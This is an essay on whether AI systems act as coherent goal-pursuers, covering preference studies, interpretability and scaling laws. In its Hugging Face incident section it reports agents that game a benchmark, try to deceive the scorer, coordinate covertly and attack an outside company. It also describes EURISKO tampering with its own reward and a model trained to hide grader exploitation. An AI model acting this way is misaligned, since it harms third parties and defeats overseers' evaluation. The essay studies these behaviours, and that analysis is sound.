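Other tests from 2026 also found partial consistency. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models scored between 0.957 and a perfect 1.000 on transitivity. They did worst on the requirement that adding a third option not change the choice between the first two. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave each of five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which differed in severity and order. In 36 of the 60 resulting sets of choices, the model's choices fitted a single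 ranking of moral principles, but no model managed this in all 12 of its sets. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study that found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and fewer violations when models reasoned for longer.

Models also struggle to estimate other people's preferences consistently. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $30 for a tent and $20 for a lamp, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate the customer for swapping the tent for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran checks of this kind and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises such estimates. These checks concern a model's estimates of a person's preferences, and the model's own preferences could still be more consistent.

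There seem to be no published preference tests of this kind on models known to date from after the middle of 2026.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A utility maximiser acts on its utility function, as well as answering questions in line with it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do both. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other named one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged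 the two entries without knowing which was which.

If the utilities acted as motives, the entries written for a preferred outcome should have won more than half the time. They won 51.2 percent of the time, with a margin of error that included 50. Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models could have done better work, and found that they could. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, the resulting entry won 76.8 percent of the time. When the prompt called the model a "world-class" writer or translator rather than a "skilled" one, the entry won 61.2 percent of the time.

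When the sponsor proposed to fund something plainly harmful, the models' entries got worse and won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor. This weakens the objection that the models may not have believed in the sponsor. They took some account of what a win would pay for, but they did not try harder for the outcomes they had said they preferred.

This is a serious problem for anyone who interprets the fitted utilities as goals. The coherence argument requires a system to act as if it maximised expected utility in everything it does. But here, a function that predicted almost all of a model's answers in one setting predicted nothing about its effort in another. The result is limited because the seven models didn't include the largest ones from OpenAI or Anthropic, and because writing an essay takes far less time than the tasks companies now give to agents. A model could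 also have goals that these questions don't reveal.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the matter from the other end. They ignored what models claim to prefer and looked at how they fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake each time. A system without a stable goal should make different mistakes each time. Statisticians already have a way to separate the two:

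$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose a controller should set a room to 20 degrees. If it always sets 23, its average squared error is 9, all of it from bias. If it sets 17 half the time and 23 the other half, its average squared error is still 9. All of that error is variance, because the average setting is right. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first controller and 1 for the second.

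They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally giving each model at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

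The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question by whether they were longer or shorter than the median. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps the model has often gone wrong when an attempt runs unusually long, whereas a larger budget gives it a chance to find and correct mistakes. The reduction in incoherence with a larger budget agrees with what Ajayi and colleagues found when they switched reasoning on.

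On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

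Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will often resemble industrial accidents and are less likely to involve the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This inference warrants caution for several reasons.

- Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a system becomes steadier. If a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, its incoherence is 40 percent. If a larger one has 1 and 2, its incoherence is 67 percent, yet it is less erratic as well as more accurate.
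- The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of them rewarded the wrong thing to any important degree. They expect that where developers do reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve, which is why they recommend more work on badly specified goals.
- Combining several attempts reduces variance. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged. An agent can't usually undo its actions and try again, as they point out, but it can check its plans before acting.
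- They argue that a system which optimises a fixed objective is vanishingly rare among all the systems that could exist. But developers do not pick systems at random.

A system with a fixed goal can also behave in varied ways, as a chess program does when it plays a different opening in every game with the fixed goal of winning. Hägele and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring results rather than the steps that led to them, but for their open-ended safety questions they could only measure how much the wording of the answers varied.

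Their results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, who tested whether a model's typical answers to different short questions were consistent with each other. Mazeika and colleagues found each typical answer by averaging over repeated attempts, which removes much of the variation between attempts that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure, so a model could rank 500 outcomes almost perfectly and still fail unpredictably at a long task. The two studies do support different fears. A stable ranking would matter most in a system that could also carry out long plans reliably, and in early 2026 the models that Hägele and colleagues tested could not do so on hard tasks.

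### The Hugging Face incident

Half a year later, a large group of newer agents kept up an organised effort for several days. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

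METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of why. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. They soon worked out what the flags were, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents spent days looking for general ways to deceive the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking for information about how the scorer worked more than for the answers themselves.

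The agents divided up the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something useful to the group. Some of those agents thought they had already seen too much to get a valid score, so they may have felt they had little to lose. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

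Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and left much of the reading to AI tools that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of the agents' motives.

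The incident shows instrumental convergence in a narrow sense. The agents had different pieces of software to attack, but many came to seek the same things without being told to: information, allies, influence over the scorer and control over the record of their own behaviour. However, the theorems about power average over a huge variety of goals, and these agents all had the same kind of goal, a passing mark from one scorer. The evidence would be stronger if agents with unrelated tasks and no common scorer had behaved in the same way.

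One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader suggested that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. The reader offered this as a less worrying account, but it is more or less what instrumental convergence means, since the theory doesn't require machines to value power for its own sake.

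There is less evidence of stable goals that outlast a task. The effort died down after many of the agents' runs ended, and METR did not investigate whether the same models pursue anything similar in ordinary use. The agents also behaved differently from one another. Most of those that OpenAI launched never joined the main message board, and METR's report describes one that judged the attack malicious and declined to take part. An ideal maximiser would make the same choice whenever it had the same information and options, but these agents had seen different messages, so their differences are only weak evidence against maximisation.

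The incident fits a careful reading of *The Hot Mess of AI*, though it counts against a quick reading on which long tasks lead only to scattered failures. An impossible task with a scorer attached is a badly specified goal, and Hägele and colleagues expected consistent errors to dominate for such goals. Sharing results may also have helped the agents catch one another's mistakes, much as averaging several answers reduces error.

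### Whether the theory can fail a test

Both believers and sceptics can fit the incident into what they already thought. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, had complained about this sort of flexibility eight months earlier in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods give AI systems strange, unpredictable preferences, and that a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone in pursuing them.

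Barnett and colleagues ask for a prediction about earlier systems that could turn out wrong, not for an example of a hostile superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares count harmful behaviour as support for their theory but discount friendly behaviour, because training would produce it whatever the system's real goals were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, they argue, it is reasonable to assume an ordinary motive. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, are all things people do, so they fit human-like drives better than alien ones.

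After somebody reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that arguments can be sound without experiments, and that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until a system is capable enough to benefit from it. A model that can't yet work out how to deceive its trainers won't do so, whatever its goals. The same reader complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a human who became superintelligent might be just as dangerous.

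The first reply is correct about logic. But if the decisive behaviour appears only once a system is strong enough to succeed, then no observation of weaker systems can count against the theory, and good behaviour by those systems can't reassure anyone. People who accept this have to rest their case on the argument alone, so each step of it needs to be very secure. Barnett and colleagues also overreach, because their complaint is about one book and doesn't apply to everything that theorists of ideal agents have claimed. The theorems are mathematics and don't need experimental support, but the claim that trained systems will come to resemble the agents in the theorems is empirical, and the experiments on preferences test it.

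The Hugging Face incident doesn't fully fit either side's view. Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that remains true of these agents. They had also named reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task, as one of the most plausible risks, and the incident was a large-scale case of it. It also fits their expectation of an intermediate period in which developers can observe failures and correct them. But they used the term for a familiar fault that companies would patch from one version to the next. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents on an outside company is closer to what the theorists had warned about.

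A fairer test would need a prediction, made in advance, on which the two sides disagree. If models have stable goals, preferences measured in one setting should predict what a model will work for in another. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is the closest to such a test so far, and the prediction failed on short writing tasks. Anyone who thinks those models were too weak to show the effect could say how capable a model would have to be before failing to show it counted against the theory.

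## How well learned and logical systems are understood in practice

Zhou and Ackerman, like the other researchers who tested models' preferences, studied language models from the outside, through their answers and essays. People who favour analysable designs often assume that trained networks can hardly be studied any other way, whereas anyone can read a system written in logic. Understanding a system can mean proving how anything that fits a definition must behave, inspecting the mechanism inside a built system, or predicting what a built system will do. The theorems about ideal agents provide only the first kind of understanding. Finding out whether logical systems are also easier to inspect and predict requires looking at systems that people have built.

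### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, the largest attempt to build general intelligence from hand-written logic. He thought earlier programs failed because they lacked common sense. A medical program of the time might diagnose a rusty car with measles if the user entered reddish spots. Lenat's staff therefore wrote down things that everyone knows but encyclopaedias leave out. They started from two test sentences, one stating that Napoleon died in 1821 and the other that Wellington was greatly saddened. Understanding them requires knowledge of death, war, and why a general might mourn his enemy. Lenat expected that, with enough of this knowledge, Cyc would learn the rest by reading and later by running experiments.

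According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc accumulated about 30 million assertions, cost about $200 million and took about 2,000 person-years of work. In 1990 Lenat expected Cyc to be ready to learn by reading in about 1995. In 2001 he expected it to hold 100 million assertions by 2007, roughly the number he thought a typical person knows. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc. In 2025 Liu found no sign that it would ever achieve general intelligence and judged the project a failure.

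Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, judges the project more favourably. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, he credits it with techniques for large-scale reasoning and for representing context that have since affected most people's lives. Lenat's company, Cycorp, also stayed in business for decades. Even if Cyc disappointed its designer, it could still have been easy to understand.

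Individual answers from Cyc are very easy to inspect. If a user asks whether Manitoba is a political subdivision of Canada, Cyc combines the fact that Manitoba is a Canadian province with the rule that every Canadian province is a political subdivision of Canada, and it can print both with its answer. MIT Technology Review described a project at the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart operation. The system was supposed to return the right patients with a clear chain of logical reasoning for each choice. If the chain contains a mistake, a doctor can point to the line where it occurs. A language model can also write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it.

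### Thirty million readable rules

One person would need about 42 years to read every assertion in Cyc, spending ten seconds on each and reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The project has lasted roughly that long.

Reading the rules would not be enough, because some errors come from missing rules. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. It had a correct rule that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and it applied the rule to the statue as well. Nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

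Many of Cyc's rules also hold only by default. From "Pingu is a bird" it infers that Pingu can fly, and it withdraws the conclusion if somebody adds that Pingu is a penguin. This is sensible, and people reason the same way, but nobody can tell what a rule will do from reading it alone, because another rule might override it. Cycorp tried to keep assertions organised by sorting them into contexts, so that "Socrates is alive" could hold for 450 BC but not for today. By 2010 a version of Cyc for researchers had more than 20,000 of these contexts, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to decide where a new assertion belonged.

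Cyc's language is so expressive that no software can find everything that follows from a set of assertions, and a general-purpose procedure is very slow. Cycorp therefore added specialised procedures for particular kinds of question until it had more than 1,000, plus further modules to choose among them. Users could adjust over 150 settings, such as how long to search. In 2007 the developers found six combinations of settings with which Cyc could answer nearly all of their test questions. They found these by testing, since nobody could work out from the rules which questions Cyc would answer in time. They also found that the system ran faster without its most general procedure, and in 2010 they switched that procedure off permanently.

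Anonymous former employees have described Cyc's code in online discussions. One recalled scrolling through systems written 20 years apart that duplicated each other, with nothing to show which still worked. Another claimed that programmers with deadlines often hand-coded results that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general principles. Nobody has verified these accounts. If the second is right, even Cyc's designer was mistaken about how it produced some of its answers.

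Outsiders had less information about Cyc. In 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to logical AI, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could do. That reflects Cycorp's secrecy more than any flaw in the logical approach.

### A logical program that cheated

EURISKO, a program Lenat wrote before Cyc, was an even clearer warning. It could generate its own rules of thumb, and it scored each one by how valuable its contributions had been. One of the first rules it generated soon had nearly the highest possible score, but Lenat's team read the rule and at first could not see why. After watching it closely, they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

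On other nights, EURISKO changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It could then fully meet those standards by doing nothing until morning. Lenat eventually had to put some of the code where EURISKO couldn't change it.

This was reward tampering in a program made entirely of readable rules, nearly thirty years before Ring and Orseau described their delusion box. Because the rules were readable, the team could establish exactly what this one did once they knew where to look, which is often impossible with a trained network. But readability did not let them predict the trick. Lenat would not have seen that as a flaw, since he and Edward Feigenbaum later wrote that a program is useful for research only if it can do things its designers don't expect.

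Neither program is an expected-utility maximiser, so neither is evidence against the theorems about ideal agents. A logical system designed for proof from the start, like the CompCert compiler, might do much better. But CompCert performs a narrow task with an exact specification. Cyc's developers tried to write down knowledge of everything, and the system lost much of its transparency as it grew.

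### Tracing a computation in a network

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. It passes these through many layers, each of which alters them, and ends with a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Whoever runs the model can inspect the numbers at every step but has no guide to what they mean.

Researchers understand some small networks almost completely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites one that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 10 plus 5 is 3. It represented each number as a set of rotations, combined the rotations, and got the answer from where they ended up, rather than carrying digits as a person would. Researchers understood this only after taking the trained network apart, but they could then explain how it solved the whole task.

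Large models are harder, because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to get round this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, with a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out in a companion paper. It has four steps:

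1. They train a substitute for part of the model. It replaces the neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time.
2. They label a feature by looking at the pieces of text that activate it. One might respond to mentions of Texas, for example.
3. For a single prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the final output, and they discard the minor influences. The result is a diagram of the computation.
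4. They return to the original model, suppress or add features, and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The researchers' simplest case is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers Austin. It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The diagram of the model's computation showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely answer. There was also a more direct link from Dallas to Austin.

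Lindsey and colleagues then tested the diagram. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that an intermediate step about the state, which nobody had designed, affected the answer.

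Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to find something like planning. When they asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader while hiding this aim. Features connected with those biases were active in every conversation, including those unrelated to grading. Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the aim, which made it much easier to recognise.

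### What the tracing misses

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even for these they estimate that they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model in this kind of inspection would barely reduce the suspicion that it was dangerous.

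Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an inspection catches a quarter of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. It removes 25 models and passes 975, of which 75 are still dangerous. A model that passes therefore has a 7.7 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 percent before the inspection.

Some of the difficulty comes from the features themselves. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction made of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features evidently left out something that mattered. The features researchers find also depend on the text they use. In one case, features learned from chat conversations included a good match for refusing a harmful request, while those learned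 from general text did not. This dependence makes it harder to regard features as the basic units of the model's computation.

Sharkey and colleagues add that the usual methods describe the numbers passing through a network, but describe the weights that transform them only indirectly. These methods also mostly treat features as separate items, although how features are arranged relative to one another seems to carry meaning. And the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature. Better tools may solve some of these problems, but the lack of a definition suggests that researchers may still be dividing networks into the wrong parts.

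In 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team, one of the leading groups, had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems that bear directly on safety, measuring its progress on test tasks. Nanda, the head of the team, explained the change in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could often tell when it was being tested. Adding a simple direction to the model's internal numbers had affected this ability more than complicated methods had. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reported the same year that Nanda saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

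In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That is a reasonable defence of ambitious research, but it doesn't bring complete understanding any closer. The experts changed course because of their judgement about what is likely to work, and they have not proved that the mechanisms are unreadable.

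### The part of a model that it can put into words

A July 2026 paper suggests that some of a model's computation may be much easier to read than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the "Jacobian lens", a tool for finding internal representations that a model is ready to express in words, whether or not it does. (A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.) The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space.

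Researchers at Anthropic give the example of "France". Once its representation is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, so the same representation serves many different calculations. The J-space also carries the intermediate steps when Claude solves a problem without writing anything down. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still chatted normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions.

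This is encouraging for catching a model that is scheming, since a new and complicated plan would probably need several silent steps of reasoning. But most of what a model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts, does not involve the J-space, so a harmful habit that needed no deliberation might never appear there. Outsiders have begun to check the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and notes that the findings do not settle whether Claude has experiences.

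People can already inspect parts of a large trained network and test what they find by experiment. But they cannot yet trace the reasoning behind most of its answers, as Cyc can for any answer it derives.

### Predicting an average

People can predict a system's behaviour by explaining its mechanism, but they can also predict things they can't explain. Sailors used tide tables long before anyone had a theory of gravity. Similarly, AI developers use scaling laws to forecast how well a model will predict text, based on its size and the amount of data it trains on.

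In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the number of words or pieces of words in its training data, and L is the loss, which is lower for better predictions. The 1.69 represents the part of text that no model could predict. For DeepMind's existing model Gopher, with N at 280 billion and D at 300 billion, the formula gives a loss of 1.99. It gives 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on nearly five times the data, which takes about the same computing power. DeepMind built that model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher. Other researchers later got somewhat different constants from the same data, but the approach has held up. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately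 forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Lenat had nothing like this for Cyc. He could forecast how many assertions his staff would write in a year, but he was repeatedly wrong about when Cyc would start learning by itself. In this one respect, the trained systems have been much more predictable than the logical one.

But it is hard to predict from a model's loss what a user would notice. The losses for Gopher and Chinchilla mean that the models gave the correct next word a probability of 13.6 and 14.4 percent respectively, taking the geometric mean. Nobody could predict from these figures that Chinchilla would score 67.6 percent on a broad exam of academic knowledge on which Gopher had scored 60 percent.

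Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 50 percent of the time will get about 0.1 percent of answers right. At 80 percent per step it will get about 11 percent right, and at 95 percent about 60 percent. Even if accuracy on each step improved smoothly, someone who marked only final answers would see the ability appear suddenly.

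This makes some abilities easier to forecast, if people know which ones to measure. Average loss can hide gains in rarely needed abilities. If only one word in 100,000 depends on a skill, and the loss on those words falls from 5 to 0, the overall loss falls by 0.00005, too little to notice. Trends can also reverse. On one set of questions about whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 answered them all correctly.

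Failures are even harder to forecast, because they depend on both the situation and the model. No one could predict from a loss curve that agents given impossible tasks would start looking for ways to deceive a scorer. Developers test for such failures, but so far they have found some of the most serious ones only after they happened.

### Theories of learning

Mathematicians do have theorems about systems that learn from data. A classic one concerns a learner that picks one rule out of M possible rules after seeing n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the old ones by no more than

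$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million possible rules, 10,000 examples and δ at 1 percent, the limit is about 3 percentage points. The limit holds whatever the rules are, so it is a guarantee about a learned system that nobody has looked inside.

The formula becomes useless for large networks. A network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each can take 2 to the power of 16 billion different forms, so the formula needs more than 5 billion independent examples before it gives any guarantee. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels. The same networks do well on new pictures when the labels are real, so their size can't explain their success.

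Newer theories address which of the many solutions that fit the data a network will learn. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which studies an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings of a network by how well they explain the data. After n examples, it favours the solution with the smallest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the average loss and λ measures the solution's effective complexity. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a refined one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 50. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 135 and 435, so the learner prefers the crude solution. With 100,000 they are about 10,058 and 9,576, so it prefers the refined one. The preference switches at roughly 49,000 examples. This is one reason a learner might suddenly change its method even though its data grows steadily.

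Real training doesn't weigh all settings in this way, and λ is hard to estimate for a large model. Sharkey and colleagues think that either theories of this sort have not yet produced mathematical objects that interpretability researchers can easily use, or nobody has connected the two fields. They think connecting them would be a major step.

Even a complete theory of this kind would leave a safety gap, because the classic guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the old ones. It does not cover the rare situations that most worry theorists of ideal agents.

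### AIXI, Cyc and a language model compared

No computer can run AIXI, so it can't be compared here as a built system. In 2011 Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and colleagues built a cut-down version that learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. They replaced the sum over all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, and the search over all plans with random sampling. How well the system plays depends on those shortcuts, and they measured its play by running it, as researchers do with trained networks.

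The scores in the table are rough judgements. "Current language model" means a large commercial model from 2026, although the most detailed published tracing covers a smaller model from 2024.

| System | Can people prove how anything that fits the definition behaves? | Can they inspect the mechanism? | Can they predict what the built system will do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | **High.** Its formula is explicit and supports theorems, though some results depend on the choice of universal machine. | **High on paper only.** Anyone can read the formula, but there is no running system to open up. | **None.** Nobody can build it, and people learn how cut-down versions perform by running them. |
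| Cyc | **Low.** A proof can show that an answer follows from stored assertions. It can't show that they are true, or that Cyc will find the answer in time. | **High for one answer, low for the whole.** Cyc can print its chain of reasoning, but nobody can survey 30 million assertions and 1,000 procedures. | **Low to moderate.** It suits narrow questions in a prepared field. Gaps in its knowledge cause surprises, and there is no published systematic evaluation. |
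| Current language model | **Low.** Theorems about learning mostly cover average error on familiar kinds of data, and the classic ones promise little for networks this large. | **Low to moderate.** Tracing gave insight on about a quarter of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the J-space covers only some of what a model does. | **Moderate on average, low for rare cases.** Scaling laws forecast loss well, but not which new abilities or failures will appear. |

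## Evidence of a streetlight effect in science and in alignment research

Researchers can easily study ideal agents with proofs and current language models with experiments. Those who choose either for that reason can be compared to the man in the old joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Critics first made this complaint about proofs, and some theorists now make it about experiments. Studying what is easy to study is often reasonable, so it helps to know when it is a mistake before judging either complaint.

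### When to leave the lamp

Suppose a man has dropped his key in a street. There is a 10 percent chance that it lies in the lit part, where a single search would reveal it half the time. There is a 90 percent chance that it lies in the dark part, where a single search would reveal it only 5 percent of the time. Every search costs the same. The chance that his first search succeeds is

$$\text{light: } 0.10 \times 0.50 = 0.050 \qquad\qquad \text{dark: } 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.045$$

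So he should start under the lamp, even though the key is nine times as likely to be in the dark. If that search fails, he should move to the dark. The chance that the key was in the light and he missed it is 0.05, and another search there would find it half the time, which gives 0.025, while the figure for the dark is still 0.045. (Both figures are chances from before the first search. Allowing for its failure raises them to 2.6 and 4.7 percent.) He should then search the dark 12 times before going back to the lamp.

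Searching in the light can also help indirectly. Suppose the first search has failed, he has time for ten more, and there may be a torch under the lamp that would double his chances on each search in the dark. If he makes all ten searches in the dark, he has a 38 percent chance of finding the key. If he makes one more under the lamp, finds the torch and uses it for the other nine, he has a 61 percent chance. If there is no torch, the extra search under the lamp lowers his chance by less than half a percentage point. That search is worthwhile even if the chance of a torch is only 2 percent. If he had time for only two more searches, the chance of a torch would have to be about 39 percent.

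People who study simplified systems, such as ideal agents or small models, usually argue that this work will help with the systems that are dangerous, not that the simplified systems are dangerous themselves. This is a good argument when there is plenty of time but a poor one close to a deadline. It can also justify studying simplified systems forever, unless researchers become less confident that the work will help each time it fails to produce something useful for the dangerous systems.

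### Good leads that stop people looking

Nobody knows the real probabilities in alignment research, but economists have studied what people do when they have data on only one option. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) combines a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and records of genetic research. It is a working paper, revised in 2025, and has not been peer reviewed.

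In one example of their model, five people choose among five projects in each of two rounds. A project is worth 15 with probability 0.2, 6 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.7. After the first round, everyone sees what the chosen projects were worth. Several people can choose the same project, and each gets its full value.

If they know nothing at the start, each may as well try a different project. They earn 3.6 each on average in the first round. In the second round they can all take the best project they have found, which is worth 11.0 on average, so they earn 14.6 each overall. They have a 67 percent chance of finding a project worth 15.

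Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 6. A person who tries an unknown project instead gives up 2.4 on average in the first round and can expect to gain only 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 in the second. So everyone takes the 6 in both rounds and earns 12. If one person had explored, each of the five people could have expected to gain 1.8, or 9 in total, for an average loss of 2.4 to the explorer. Accurate information has made everyone worse off, even though each person acted rationally.

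This happens only if the known project is moderately good. If people learn that a project is worthless, they explore the others, and if they learn that it is the best one, they have no need to explore.

In the experiment, 180 people in Vienna played a similar game online in groups of five, searching five mountains for hidden gems. Diamonds were worth more than rubies, and rubies more than topazes. When the researchers revealed the position of a ruby at the start, the share of unknown mountains that a group explored fell by 39 percentage points. In rounds with at least one diamond, the chance that the group found one fell by 56 points. Revealing a topaz had no clear effect. The groups that saw a ruby lost only about 3 percent of the highest possible earnings, because a ruby is still worth something. The loss would be much greater in a field where only the equivalent of a diamond is useful.

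Competition weakened the effect. The ruby reduced exploration by about 20 points when only the first three people to choose a mountain could profit from it, and made no difference when only the first person could.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the search for genes that cause disease. One of their examples is Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and they concentrated on it for years. The cause is a different gene, ABCA1, which researchers identified only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, turned up only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991. The two diseases had similar numbers of publications.

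Among 4,760 diseases, those whose best lead before 2000 was a medium one were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than those with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. The paper's abstract gives 16 points, which is close to the result for the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers. The quarter with the most researchers showed no clear effect, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

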